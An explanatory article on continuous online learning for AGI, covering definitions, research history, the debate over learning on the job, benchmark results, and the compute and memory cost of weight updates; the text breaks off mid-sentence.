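# Continuous online learning from the input stream: what it would cost to run AGI without separate training and inference

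## What it means to learn from a live stream

In continuous online learning, a machine-learning system keeps changing its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, while people use it. The system learns from each stretch of the input stream in turn, and training never ends. With today's language models, a company trains a model once, at great expense, then stops changing the weights and runs the fixed model for a very large number of users. Some researchers think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, will have to keep learning in use. If they are right, the economics of running AI will change, because companies now pay for the learning once and share the result among all users.

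In this field, "learning" refers to many processes, some of which don't change a model's weights. The differences are easiest to see by looking inside an ordinary model.

### How companies make a language model and then freeze it

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this mostly by multiplying the input by very large tables of numbers. These numbers, called weights, start out random.

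Pre-training gives them useful values. The developer feeds stretches of a huge body of text through the model and measures the loss, which is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. A learning step then has three parts. The forward pass computes the predictions and the loss. The backward pass works out, for every weight, how a small change would raise or lower that loss; this collection of slopes is the gradient. The update moves each weight a little way downhill:

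θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Developers draw text at random from the whole collection and average the gradient over many passages, so that no single document dominates the update.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, human raters or an automatic checker score them, and further updates make high-scoring answers more likely. All this happens before release. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, telling a released model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. The released model is frozen, and running it, which engineers call inference, takes only forward passes.

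A frozen model can still respond to what a user types because the conversation sits in its context window, the stretch of tokens it can process at once. For each token in the window, the model computes intermediate results, known as keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. Serving software stores them in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for every new word. This cache is temporary. It grows with the conversation, differs from user to user, and lasts until the operator clears it, while the weights stay the same for everyone. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make the same distinction in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton says "Their weights never change" in response to the suggestion that chatbots already learn about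 their users, though Javed grants that extra context changes a model's state.

The practice of freezing a model after training is older than language models. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call it the "train-then-fix" paradigm and trace it back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s that learned by playing itself and then competed with its learning switched off. AlphaGo was also frozen when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They think freezing worked in such cases because the environment did not change or was easy to simulate, or because the deployment was too brief for much to drift. Freezing is also sensible for an example in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a cat detector that is installed in a customer's cat door and never updated again.

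### The strict definition

Under a strict definition, a continuous online learner processes its input only once, in the order it arrives. It updates its weights during use and has no later phase in which it stops learning.

The first two come from the older theory of online learning. The survey *When Meta-Learning Meets Online and Continual Learning* (2023) defines online learning as learning from a stream in which examples arrive in sequence and the learner cannot revisit them. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) adds the requirement that the model update at every step, and calls learning "single-pass" if the update is optional. It uses "incremental learning" for a model that may update at any time and from any combination of examples. Much of what people loosely call online learning is incremental in this sense.

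Neither definition requires a model to keep learning while in use. A laboratory could stream a data set past a model once, in order, and then freeze the model before release. It would still count as an online learner under the textbook definition, so the last two conditions matter most here.

An online learner makes a prediction, finds out the right answer, and then adjusts. *Learning from Data Streams* warns that this cannot work where the right answers may be late or missing. Next-token prediction avoids this problem because the next token in the stream is the right answer. The problem does arise if the system learns from rewards for good advice, which is what users care about, because whether the advice was good may become clear a week later or never.

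In practice, the learner can process the stream in chunks and take one update step on each whole chunk, instead of updating after every token. A chunk of a few hundred tokens still satisfies the definition as long as the learner then moves on to the next one.

"Continual learning" is a wider term for the aim of learning new things over time without losing old ones, by any schedule or mechanism. Behdin and colleagues separate continual learning problems from the algorithms used on them, and they adopt a definition under which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents never stop learning. Checkers does not meet this definition, because researchers have solved the game and a perfect player cannot improve by learning more. Customer service in a company that keeps changing its products presumably does. Even for a continual problem, periodic retraining may be good enough.

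### Three questions that tell it from its neighbours

Three questions clear up most of the confusion about learning from a live stream: whether the weights or some temporary state changes, how often it changes, and whether it changes for one user or for everyone. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, sorts the field in a similar way, by when a capability evolves, where it is carried and how it is updated. Whose copy changes is worth asking separately, because it determines whether one set of weights can keep serving everyone.

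| | What changes | How often | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Temporary state | Every token | One conversation |
| Retrieval and memory files | Text stored outside the model | Whenever someone, or some software, edits the store | Usually one user or organisation |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, or a small add-on to them | Once per project | Whoever ordered it |
| Periodic retraining | Weights | Every few hours to every few months | Usually everyone |
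| Test-time training | Weights, often a small part of them | Every chunk or task, often with a reset afterwards | One document, task or session |
| Continuous online learning | Weights | Every chunk, without end | One user or everyone |

In-context learning is a frozen model's use of examples or instructions in its context window. *Panini* (2026) notes that the standard form lacks a rule for selecting, storing or accumulating information over time. When a conversation outgrows the window, the early part drops out. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) rightly distinguishes this truncation, which changes no weights, from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on new data.

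Retrieval works around the limit by searching a store of documents and pasting the relevant passages into the window. Some newer systems also edit the store. *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) describes some that consolidate records of past conversations and others that link and revise structured notes, with all the editing done in text.

Fine-tuning does change the weights, but the developer freezes them again when the project ends. It continues ordinary training on a narrower dataset and often updates only an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen model (LoRA is the most common kind). Test-time training comes closest to the strict definition because the model updates its weights during inference on the input it is processing, usually with next-token prediction or another objective that needs no human labels.

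A chatbot that keeps notes on its users is a harder case. The memory feature in Anthropic's Claude, as Transformer describes it, stores chat information in a separate database for the model to consult. The weights do not change, so the first question settles the case. One could object that the chatbot behaves differently next week because of what a user said today, and that this is learning in any sense a user would care about. The objection is fair for a name or a deadline but weaker for skills, because the model consulting the notes has only the abilities it had when its developer froze it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompt-based methods, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and context compression on a common test, and concluded that the kind of change in the world determines whether the adaptation has to go into the weights.

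A model that its developer retrains every night comes closer to learning from a live stream, because its weights change and the lessons last. But the weights stay fixed during the day, and the nightly run can shuffle the day's data and go over it several times, which breaks the rules about order and the single pass. Speed alone doesn't remove these differences. The code editor Cursor already completes such a cycle in about two hours, but a faster cycle that still shuffles and reuses data is a series of small batch trainings. It keeps the protections of batch training and the delay between an event and learning from it.

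The third case is a model with a small memory network that updates within a session and then resets to its starting values. Google's Titans design pairs such a network with a core that stays frozen. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method, In-Place Test-Time Training, that uses one matrix inside an ordinary layer as writable memory and rewrites it chunk by chunk. During the session, such a module meets the conditions for its own small share of the weights, but the reset erases everything it learned. The strict definition should therefore treat these weights as temporary state. An operator who saved the module at the end of each session and loaded it at the start of the next would have, at least in part, a continuous online learner without changing the architecture.

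*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer still to the definition. It runs two processes side by side. One serves the model and records its scored interactions, and the other trains an adapter on those records and loads each new version into the running server. The weights change during use and the changes persist. But the system does not learn in a single pass, because it keeps recent interactions in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly, a practice known as replay. In the test, an eight-billion-weight model had to keep following its instructions while an adaptive attacker tried to talk it out of them. With one of the training algorithms, keeping records in the buffer longer raised the success rate up to a limit of 25 updates, beyond which training became unstable. In this single small experiment of 100 scenarios, following the strictest form of the definition reduced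 performance.

### Where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning began with algorithms that learn from a stream. Temporal-difference learning, SARSA and actor-critic update an agent after each experience without storing it, as *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) recounts. When the field adopted deep neural networks, it turned to replay buffers, which let researchers reuse experience that was hard to collect and stabilized training that was unstable on a raw stream.

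*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) shows how unstable learning from a stream can be. It tested modern algorithms without their buffers on Atari games and simulated control tasks. The algorithms did badly even with the best of 30 configurations for each task, but they learned when the buffers were restored. The paper calls this the "stream barrier". According to *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (2026), the 2024 work also achieved significantly better results on streams through careful work on the optimizer, normalization, starting weights and eligibility traces, which are short-term records used to assign credit for recent outcomes. However, games and simulated robots are very different from a large language model.

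Language modelling has its own forerunner, dynamic evaluation. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, trace it to a proposal by Mikolov and co-authors in 2010 and turn it into a serious method. They cut the test text into short segments, five words long in the word-level experiments. The model first predicts a segment with its current weights, and that prediction counts towards its score. Then it takes one learning step on the segment and goes on to the next. Predicting before learning keeps the test honest. They also add a term that pulls the weights back towards their trained values:

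θ ← θ − η∇L + λ(θ_trained − θ)

The constant λ sets how fast old adaptations fade. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles in unshuffled order, the method cut the perplexity of the strongest model tested from 66.1 to 44.3. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better. On newspaper text, the method cut perplexity from 57.7 to 51.1. A follow-up paper, *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019), applied the method to Transformer-XL, an early long-context model related to today's models.

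Google DeepMind returned to the idea in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024), which describes the updated weights as "memory in weights", in contrast to memory in the context. The paper argues that the line between in-context learning and fine-tuning blurs, since both condition a model on tokens it has already processed. One experiment, which bears directly on the strict definition, ran models over 100 books in sequence, 11.8 million tokens in all. A frozen model had a total loss of 26.73 million nats (the natural unit of log-loss). A model that learned throughout reduced this to 26.38 million, and one that learned within each book but went back to its starting weights at every new one reduced it to 26.20 million.

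The model that learned continuously beat the frozen model but lost to a version that was made to forget what it had learned. Just after a change of book, it was often worse than the frozen model because its weights still suited the previous author. New text pushes old text out of a context window, but weights stay as the last update left them. The models were small, with at most a billion weights, and the authors expect that better methods could close the gap.

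Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, repeated the exercise on current open models, updating only some of the late layers after each 128-token chunk and resetting them after each document. The updates lowered loss on books by 5 to 8 per cent in models with standard attention, but by less than 1 per cent in hybrid models, most of whose layers use "linear" attention, which needs less computation. Saka explains that linear attention already maintains a table of numbers that changes with every token, so a learning step has little left to add. In such designs there is little distinction between weights and state. The models answered questions about a document less accurately when they were given only its last part, and learning steps on the full text recovered none of the lost accuracy. The updates had picked up style and vocabulary. The models had not been trained to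 learn this way, so the result is a lower bound on what such updates can achieve, but it does favour the chatbot's notes as a place to keep facts.

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, a research programme from the University of Alberta, is the fullest statement of the strict view. In it, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) call for "temporal uniformity", meaning that the agent's algorithms treat all moments alike, with no special training periods, and an agent that learns at all learns on every time step. They accept that departures may sometimes be worthwhile, and acknowledge that the plan goes against current practice, which uses offline learning and prepared training sets.

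The plan has twelve steps and begins about as simply as it could. A linear predictor receives an endless series of examples while the relation it is trying to learn slowly drifts. Each weight follows the rule

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ(y* − y)xᵢ

where xᵢ is the (normalized) input, y the prediction, y* the right answer and αᵢ a step size that belongs to that weight alone. The system has to learn the step sizes too, so that weights on useful inputs move quickly and the others hardly at all. The second step adds the discovery of new features, and later ones bring in control, planning and abstraction.

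Four years later, Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue the programme. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton calls the second step, now named continual deep learning, almost the most important because it would make the other steps possible. It remains unsolved. Javed says the obstacle is algorithmic, since anyone can update a large model on a single stream today, but the update damages what the model already knew. Sutton considers this "totally curable", but Javed does not expect the cure to work on existing models, because the new algorithms have to learn how to learn from the start, which requires training a new model from scratch.

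## Does general intelligence require learning on the job?

Sutton and Javed are prepared to start again with new models because they think learning should never stop. Other researchers have reached similar views by different routes. The argument they share runs roughly like this:

1. Much valuable work depends on knowledge that a worker can get only by doing the job.
2. Developers cannot collect that knowledge beforehand or build a simulator that teaches it.
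3. Context windows and notes cannot hold it well enough to take the place of learning.
4. The weights therefore have to keep changing while the system works.

Few people in the debate deny that knowledge from the job matters. They disagree mostly about whether a context window can supply it, because a frozen model that could learn a job by reading its own history would need no weight updates.

### Knowledge that appears only on the job

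The usual example is a new employee. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months or more to become a net benefit, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Even a capable new hire doesn't yet know how the organisation works, what its customers complain about or which mistakes keep recurring. A deployed model encounters the same kind of information every day, but its weights don't change in response.

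Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give a more general reason. Real-life data is heavy-tailed, meaning new kinds of case keep turning up however much data one has collected. It is also non-stationary, meaning the patterns change. A larger training set fixes neither problem. Fine-tuning on data closer to the job helps, but it takes a lot of human work and may fail, because nobody designed the model to be adaptable. In their view a deployed model learns "essentially nothing", and engineers do its learning for it by collecting data, choosing objectives and building the next version. A toddler with a new toy can switch unaided between trying things at random, copying another child and following an adult's instructions.

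Change over time is a reason to keep updating the system, but a company can do that by retraining its model every month, with a delay of a few weeks. Unusual cases are a better argument for learning on the job. A quirk of one firm's accounting software may be missing from the next training set, or too rare in it to affect a model trained on everyone's data. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik write only that the inability to learn may account for some of the difficulties of deployment.

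### Skills that cannot be practised in a simulator

A model might not need to learn on the job if it could practise on a good imitation of it. Laboratories already train models this way, using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. According to Patel, they are betting that a model that practises millions of such tasks in thousands of environments will acquire problem-solving skills that work anywhere.

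Patel's doubts start with computer use, which has improved much more slowly than coding or mathematics even though it is easy to check whether the right item was ordered. He mentions several causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, but he thinks people underrate the difficulty of replaying the same task many times. A laboratory can give a thousand coding agents identical copies of a software project, but it can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. It can build clones of common websites and applications, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can write these clones themselves.

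Clones would not help an AI learn to build a business, win court cases, trade profitably or run an election campaign. The results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times, changing one decision each time, to find out which ones mattered. An AI would have to learn these skills from a small amount of real experience.

This argument is convincing about elections, but it also raises a problem for continuous learning. Models depend on replay because they learn so little from each example. Patel estimates that they learn roughly a millionth as efficiently as humans. A model that needs thousands of attempts to master a checkout page will not learn to run a company from one attempt just because its weights can change. Anyone relying on this argument therefore needs a far more efficient learning algorithm as well as a live stream.

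The laboratories hope that enough practice in simulators will give models a general ability to learn quickly within a session. Patel calls this an open empirical question. He doubts it, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, remarked that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when serving long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks does not carry over to long ones, but admits that he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because Amodei was explaining a fault in how models handle long inputs, which is weak evidence about whether skills transfer from one kind of work to another.

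Dupoux and colleagues also rely on simulation. In their design, System A learns by observation, System B learns by acting, and System M controls which data get attention and when to switch between the two. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* explains that Systems A and B learn during the agent's lifetime while System M stays fixed. System M improves over millions of simulated lifetimes, in a process that rewards agents for learning fast in varied surroundings. The simulators would have to run faster than real time and have realistic physics and social behaviour.

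So the agent would learn how to learn in the simulator and then pick up the content in the real world. The laboratories are betting on much the same approach, except that their agents would keep what they learn on the job in the context window.

### The big world hypothesis and Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed have a more fundamental reason for continuous learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. According to the summary of a talk by Javed in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot represent the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the best value function (the estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation). Everything it knows is an approximation, and one that works well this week may work badly next week. It does better if it keeps adapting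 to the part of the world it is in than if it settles on one approximation for the whole world. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and Javed apply the same reasoning to simulators, which are also much simpler than the world, and argue that synthetic data is "a big mistake".

Even a bigger agent is smaller than the world that contains it. Earlier formal versions of the hypothesis limited the agent's capacity by hand, which invited the objection that developers should simply build bigger agents. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out that such limits can be ad hoc, and they define a setting in which being part of the environment constrains the agent, whatever its capacity.

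Even in this form, the hypothesis doesn't show that general intelligence requires changing weights. It gives a reason to expect a learner that keeps adapting to outperform a fixed one of the same size. The advantage varies by job, and a frozen model might still do most intellectual work well enough. The hypothesis also doesn't specify where the adaptation has to happen. A model that responds to its context is also adapting, through temporary activations instead of changes to its weights.

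Sutton and Javed worked at Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, before they started Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, so the company is aiming at the strict form of continuous online learning. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas.

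A lecture abstract published by MIT CSAIL outlines his architecture. Every component learns continually, and the agent keeps inventing abstractions. It creates a new feature, sets itself the problem of achieving it, learns to solve that problem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with that model.

The Sequoia Capital interview also gives a compute target of a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* equates this with the power of a human brain. An agent running continuously at 20 watts would use about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, so the energy cost of learning would hardly matter. But BetaKit describes the target as Oak Lab's "holy grail" and the venture as still in its earliest stages, so the figure is no guide to what continuous learning costs today.

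### Could a long enough context do the same work?

Patel fairly presents the case against his own view. If six months on the job make an employee useful, perhaps a model can keep those six months in its context window. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't absurd. Someone who takes in 150 words a minute for 1,000 working hours gets through 9 million words, or about 12 million tokens. Transformer puts the longest windows at 1 to 2 million tokens, so the text alone would be 6 to 12 times too long. Video would fill a window much faster.

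Several people think progress on frozen models will be enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning was probably another problem that is "not as difficult as it seems". He mentioned evidence for this, but the quoted remark doesn't describe it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models without continual learning would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at roughly their current level. He may well be right, but his argument is about the models' impact and doesn't settle whether general intelligence requires continual learning.

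Patel objects to long contexts because a KV cache cannot keep growing as a model learns from more and more users. That is true of a single record of everything, but an agent with one job needs only the history of that job. His other objection is harder to answer. People compress what they learn, and he thinks compression helps them generalise. A context window holds material at nearly full fidelity, which Patel likens to the recall of the rare people who remember random tables of numbers for years.

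Notes and other external memories do compress, but agents that use them still face the stability–plasticity dilemma, the conflict between keeping old knowledge and taking in new. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) show that when agents store their experience outside the weights, the dilemma returns at retrieval, because old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context window. A larger store does not help if the agent keeps retrieving the wrong entries.

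People who expect longer contexts to solve continual learning may be thinking of an easier problem, which is remembering everything that has happened on a job rather than becoming good at it. With an almost unlimited context, an assistant could recall every client's preferences and every past decision. It might still lack the skill that comes from practising a task that matters to one employer and hardly anyone else. To acquire that skill, it would probably need reinforcement learning aimed at the tasks it was failing.

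The same distinction counts against simple forms of weight updating. Saka's models picked up style and vocabulary from their learning steps, but not facts. A system could keep updating its weights by predicting the next token without becoming skilled at the job.

### What the tests show

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of problems in six domains: software engineering, radio spectrum monitoring, disease forecasting, database querying, strategic games and sales forecasting. The problems in each sequence share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through them. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and is scored on the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, a migration renames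 tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model could do well on such problems without learning anything. To separate learning from ability, the team ran every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem, and compared the average rewards:

normalized gain = (r_experienced − r_fresh) / (r_max − r_fresh)

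If a system averages 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25 per cent. The best system's gain was about the same.

| System | Model | Normalized gain (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
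| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, ACE keeps a playbook that it revises after each problem, and the notepad lets the model write its own notes. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. Their figures support this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched in-context learning in both gain and cost when both used the same model.

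Many systems reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it despite feedback. GPT-5.4 with its full history learned within one version of a task but carried almost nothing over to the next version. In the disease task, no system found the structure that human experts had judged learnable.

Even a perfect learner could not gain 100 per cent, though. In the radio task, the agent maps channels over 90 scans and is scored on all 13 from the start, although some are almost silent for the first 60 scans. A quarter of the headroom is therefore rather more than a quarter of what a perfect learner could gain.

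*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of tasks affects such results. It compares streams built so that solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier tasks are useful later with naive streams, which don't guarantee this. The tasks cover coding, deep research and language reasoning. The controlled streams showed clearer differences in how well memory designs took in new experience. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often brought only small gains and sometimes made the agent worse. A real job probably falls between the two kinds of stream, so scores on deliberately linked tasks may overstate how well an agent would learn at work.

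*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower ability, keeping track of facts that change. Its benchmark, OAKS, reveals a long text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and asks the same questions after every chunk. The right answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average. One part uses synthetic stories of 128,000 tokens, and the other uses 39 novels with 870 multiple-choice questions that human readers checked. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 39.4 per cent on the stories and 57.5 per cent on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro reached 66.3 and 75.5 per cent.

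The stories take up a small part of the longest context windows, so lack of room can't explain Gemini's errors. Models did worse on facts that changed often. Some kept giving old answers, while others changed theirs repeatedly when nothing had happened. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the stories fell to 51.3 per cent when retrieval gave it only the 30 most relevant chunks. Three memory systems built on a small Qwen model scored lower than simple retrieval overall, though one, MemAgent, did slightly better on the facts that changed most.

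One result supports Lambert's position. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9 per cent on the stories when it answered immediately and 60.3 per cent when it reasoned first, with no change to its weights.

Later tests use newer models and longer pieces of work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 "ladders" of five linked assignments, written by more than 50 professionals. An agent has to pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the ladders, even with feedback and one chance to revise. An agent that fails an early assignment can't attempt the later ones, so the 47.7 per cent figure understates how many it could do. The pass rate also mixes learning with ability, which the gain measure was designed to separate.

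*MemoryArena* (2026) found that agents had low success rates on linked tasks whether they used long contexts, memory systems or retrieval, and switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the scores only slightly. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains with 100 connected subtasks each, is a little more encouraging. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in sequence, though the benefit varied widely between models and domains. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same approach to machine-learning research. In its tasks, an agent forms hypotheses, runs code and chooses a solution within a fixed budget.

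These results are good evidence that the context and memory methods of 2026 do not yet replace learning on the job, but they are no evidence that changing the weights would work better. Asawa and colleagues hope that others will add weight-updating methods to their benchmark, and Kim and colleagues leave such methods to future work. Until someone tests both kinds of learner on the same sequences, the conclusion that the weights must change because notes are not enough rests only on argument.

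### What the laboratories predicted and what they sell

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. The prediction is hard to judge because he could have meant that models would keep changing their weights during use, or only that they would improve with experience by some means.

On the stricter reading, there is little sign by late 2026 that it has come true. The memory features that companies sell, Claude's included, do not change the weights. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex use predefined procedures for saving memories and reusable skills, and the agent has some choice over what to keep. *Continual Learning Exam* describes learning as an update to two things, the model's parameters θ and a stored state s. For an agent with a frozen model, the update takes the form

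(θ, s) → (θ, s′)

so that experience alters only the stored state. All 17 configurations in the exam worked this way.

Some commercial services change weights. Google's Vertex AI lets customers fine-tune Gemini models with LoRA, but this is ordinary fine-tuning on data the customer prepared. Cursor's two-hour batch retraining comes closer to learning on the job because its data come from use. Google's Titans is a published research design.

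Douglas has a better case on the looser reading. Agents with frozen models improve with experience, and the best of them achieved a quarter of the possible improvement on Continual Learning Bench. But the best agent in the October exam failed to finish three-quarters of its ladders, which is hard to call satisfying.

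## The compute and memory cost of one learning step

All the agents in the Continual Learning Exam kept their weights frozen. For a single user, updating the weights during use would take about three times as much arithmetic as running a frozen model and, with standard methods, about sixteen times as much memory. The arithmetic costs little, but the memory is a problem because the operator needs all of it however slowly the input arrives.

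A useful example is a learner the size of Composer 2.5, the coding model in Cursor's editor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives its size as 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Composer is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router picks only a few for each token. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a page of technical notes on the open model that Cursor started from, the router picks 8 of 384 experts, and one more expert handles every token.

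### Two operations per weight to predict, six to learn

Engineers measure computing work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and therefore a million weights. To process one token, the chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. This takes 2 FLOP per weight, or 2 million for the layer.

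The backward pass does this kind of work twice. If X stands for the layer's inputs, W for its weights, Y = XW for its outputs and L for the loss, the chip has to compute

∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y)

∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ

The top line gives the slopes for the layer's weights, which the update uses. The bottom line gives the slopes for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer uses to compute its own slopes. Each line is a matrix multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, therefore counts 4 FLOP per weight for the backward pass and 6 for both passes. The example learner uses 64 billion FLOP to process a token with its weights frozen and 192 billion to learn from it.

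The 2-FLOP rule is less accurate for long contexts. A model's attention mechanism compares each token with earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text, whatever the number of weights. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates the ratio of attention arithmetic to weight arithmetic as T/8D, where T is the length of the text in tokens and D is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. With D at 8,192, the two are equal at about 65,000 tokens. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) reports that doubling the 64 attention heads in Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same family, would add 83 per cent to its inference arithmetic at a context of 128,000 tokens. Attention must therefore already account for most of the arithmetic at that length, which the 2-FLOP rule leaves out.

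The rule also assumes that the model uses each active weight once per token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* includes this condition because a design that sends a token through the same weights several times does more computation. Engineers sometimes choose to discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Recomputing everything raises the total from 6 FLOP to 8. Freezing most of the weights lowers the total towards 4, because the chip can skip computing the slopes for those weights.

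The count also leaves out the weight update. Adam, a widely used optimizer, needs roughly a dozen operations for every weight, active or not. Updating once every 1,000 tokens adds about 6 per cent to the example learner's arithmetic. If the learner updated after every token, the updates would take about 65 times as much arithmetic as the forward and backward passes.

### What has to stay in memory

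An operator running a frozen model has to store its weights and some working data. Models usually train with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and EleutherAI notes that developers can convert the finished weights to 16 or even 8 bits without losing much performance. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the example model's weights take up 1.04 terabytes (TB).

A learner has to store more because of the way optimizers work. Adam doesn't apply the gradient g directly. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

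m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives smaller steps to weights whose gradients are usually large.

The learner also needs a more precise copy of the weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number that can be represented after 1 is about 1.008, so rounding would erase a typical small update to a weight near 1. Mixed-precision training avoids this by using 16-bit weights for the forward and backward passes and adding the updates to a 32-bit copy. *ZeRO* (2019) counted the memory for this arrangement at 16 bytes per weight, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same accounting.

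| Stored item | Bytes per weight | Example learner (TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2.08 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2.08 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4.16 |
| Running average of gradients | 4 | 4.16 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 | 4.16 |
| Total | 16 | 16.64 |

All 1.04 trillion weights count toward the memory requirement, because the router might send the next token to any expert. A mixture-of-experts design therefore reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed.

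Activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, also take up memory, in proportion to the number of tokens in the chunk. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a 64-layer model with a model dimension of 8,192 would have to save 84 TB of activations for a batch of 4 million tokens, or about 21 megabytes per token. The example learner has a similar number of layers, since NVIDIA lists 61 for the closely related Kimi K2.6. A chunk of 1,000 tokens would therefore need about 20 gigabytes (GB). Mixture-of-experts layers may need several times that, but this would still be a small fraction of the 16.6 TB.

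In ordinary training, activations and temporary data often take up most of the memory. *AF-Muon* (2026) tested optimizers on a model with about a billion weights and 524,000 tokens per update. Its new optimizers stored about 18 per cent less state than the standard one, but peak memory fell only from 74.8 to 73.8 gibibytes because most of it held activations and temporary data. The same saving would reduce peak memory by a much larger share for a learner with one user and short chunks.

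Some protections against forgetting need still more memory. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to important weights, stores a reference copy of the trainable weights and an importance score for each one. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) puts this at 6.5 GB per task, even for a small model with adapters.

### One stream of 50 tokens a second

Suppose the example learner receives 50 tokens a second, about as fast as a chatbot writes an answer. Learning from all of them takes

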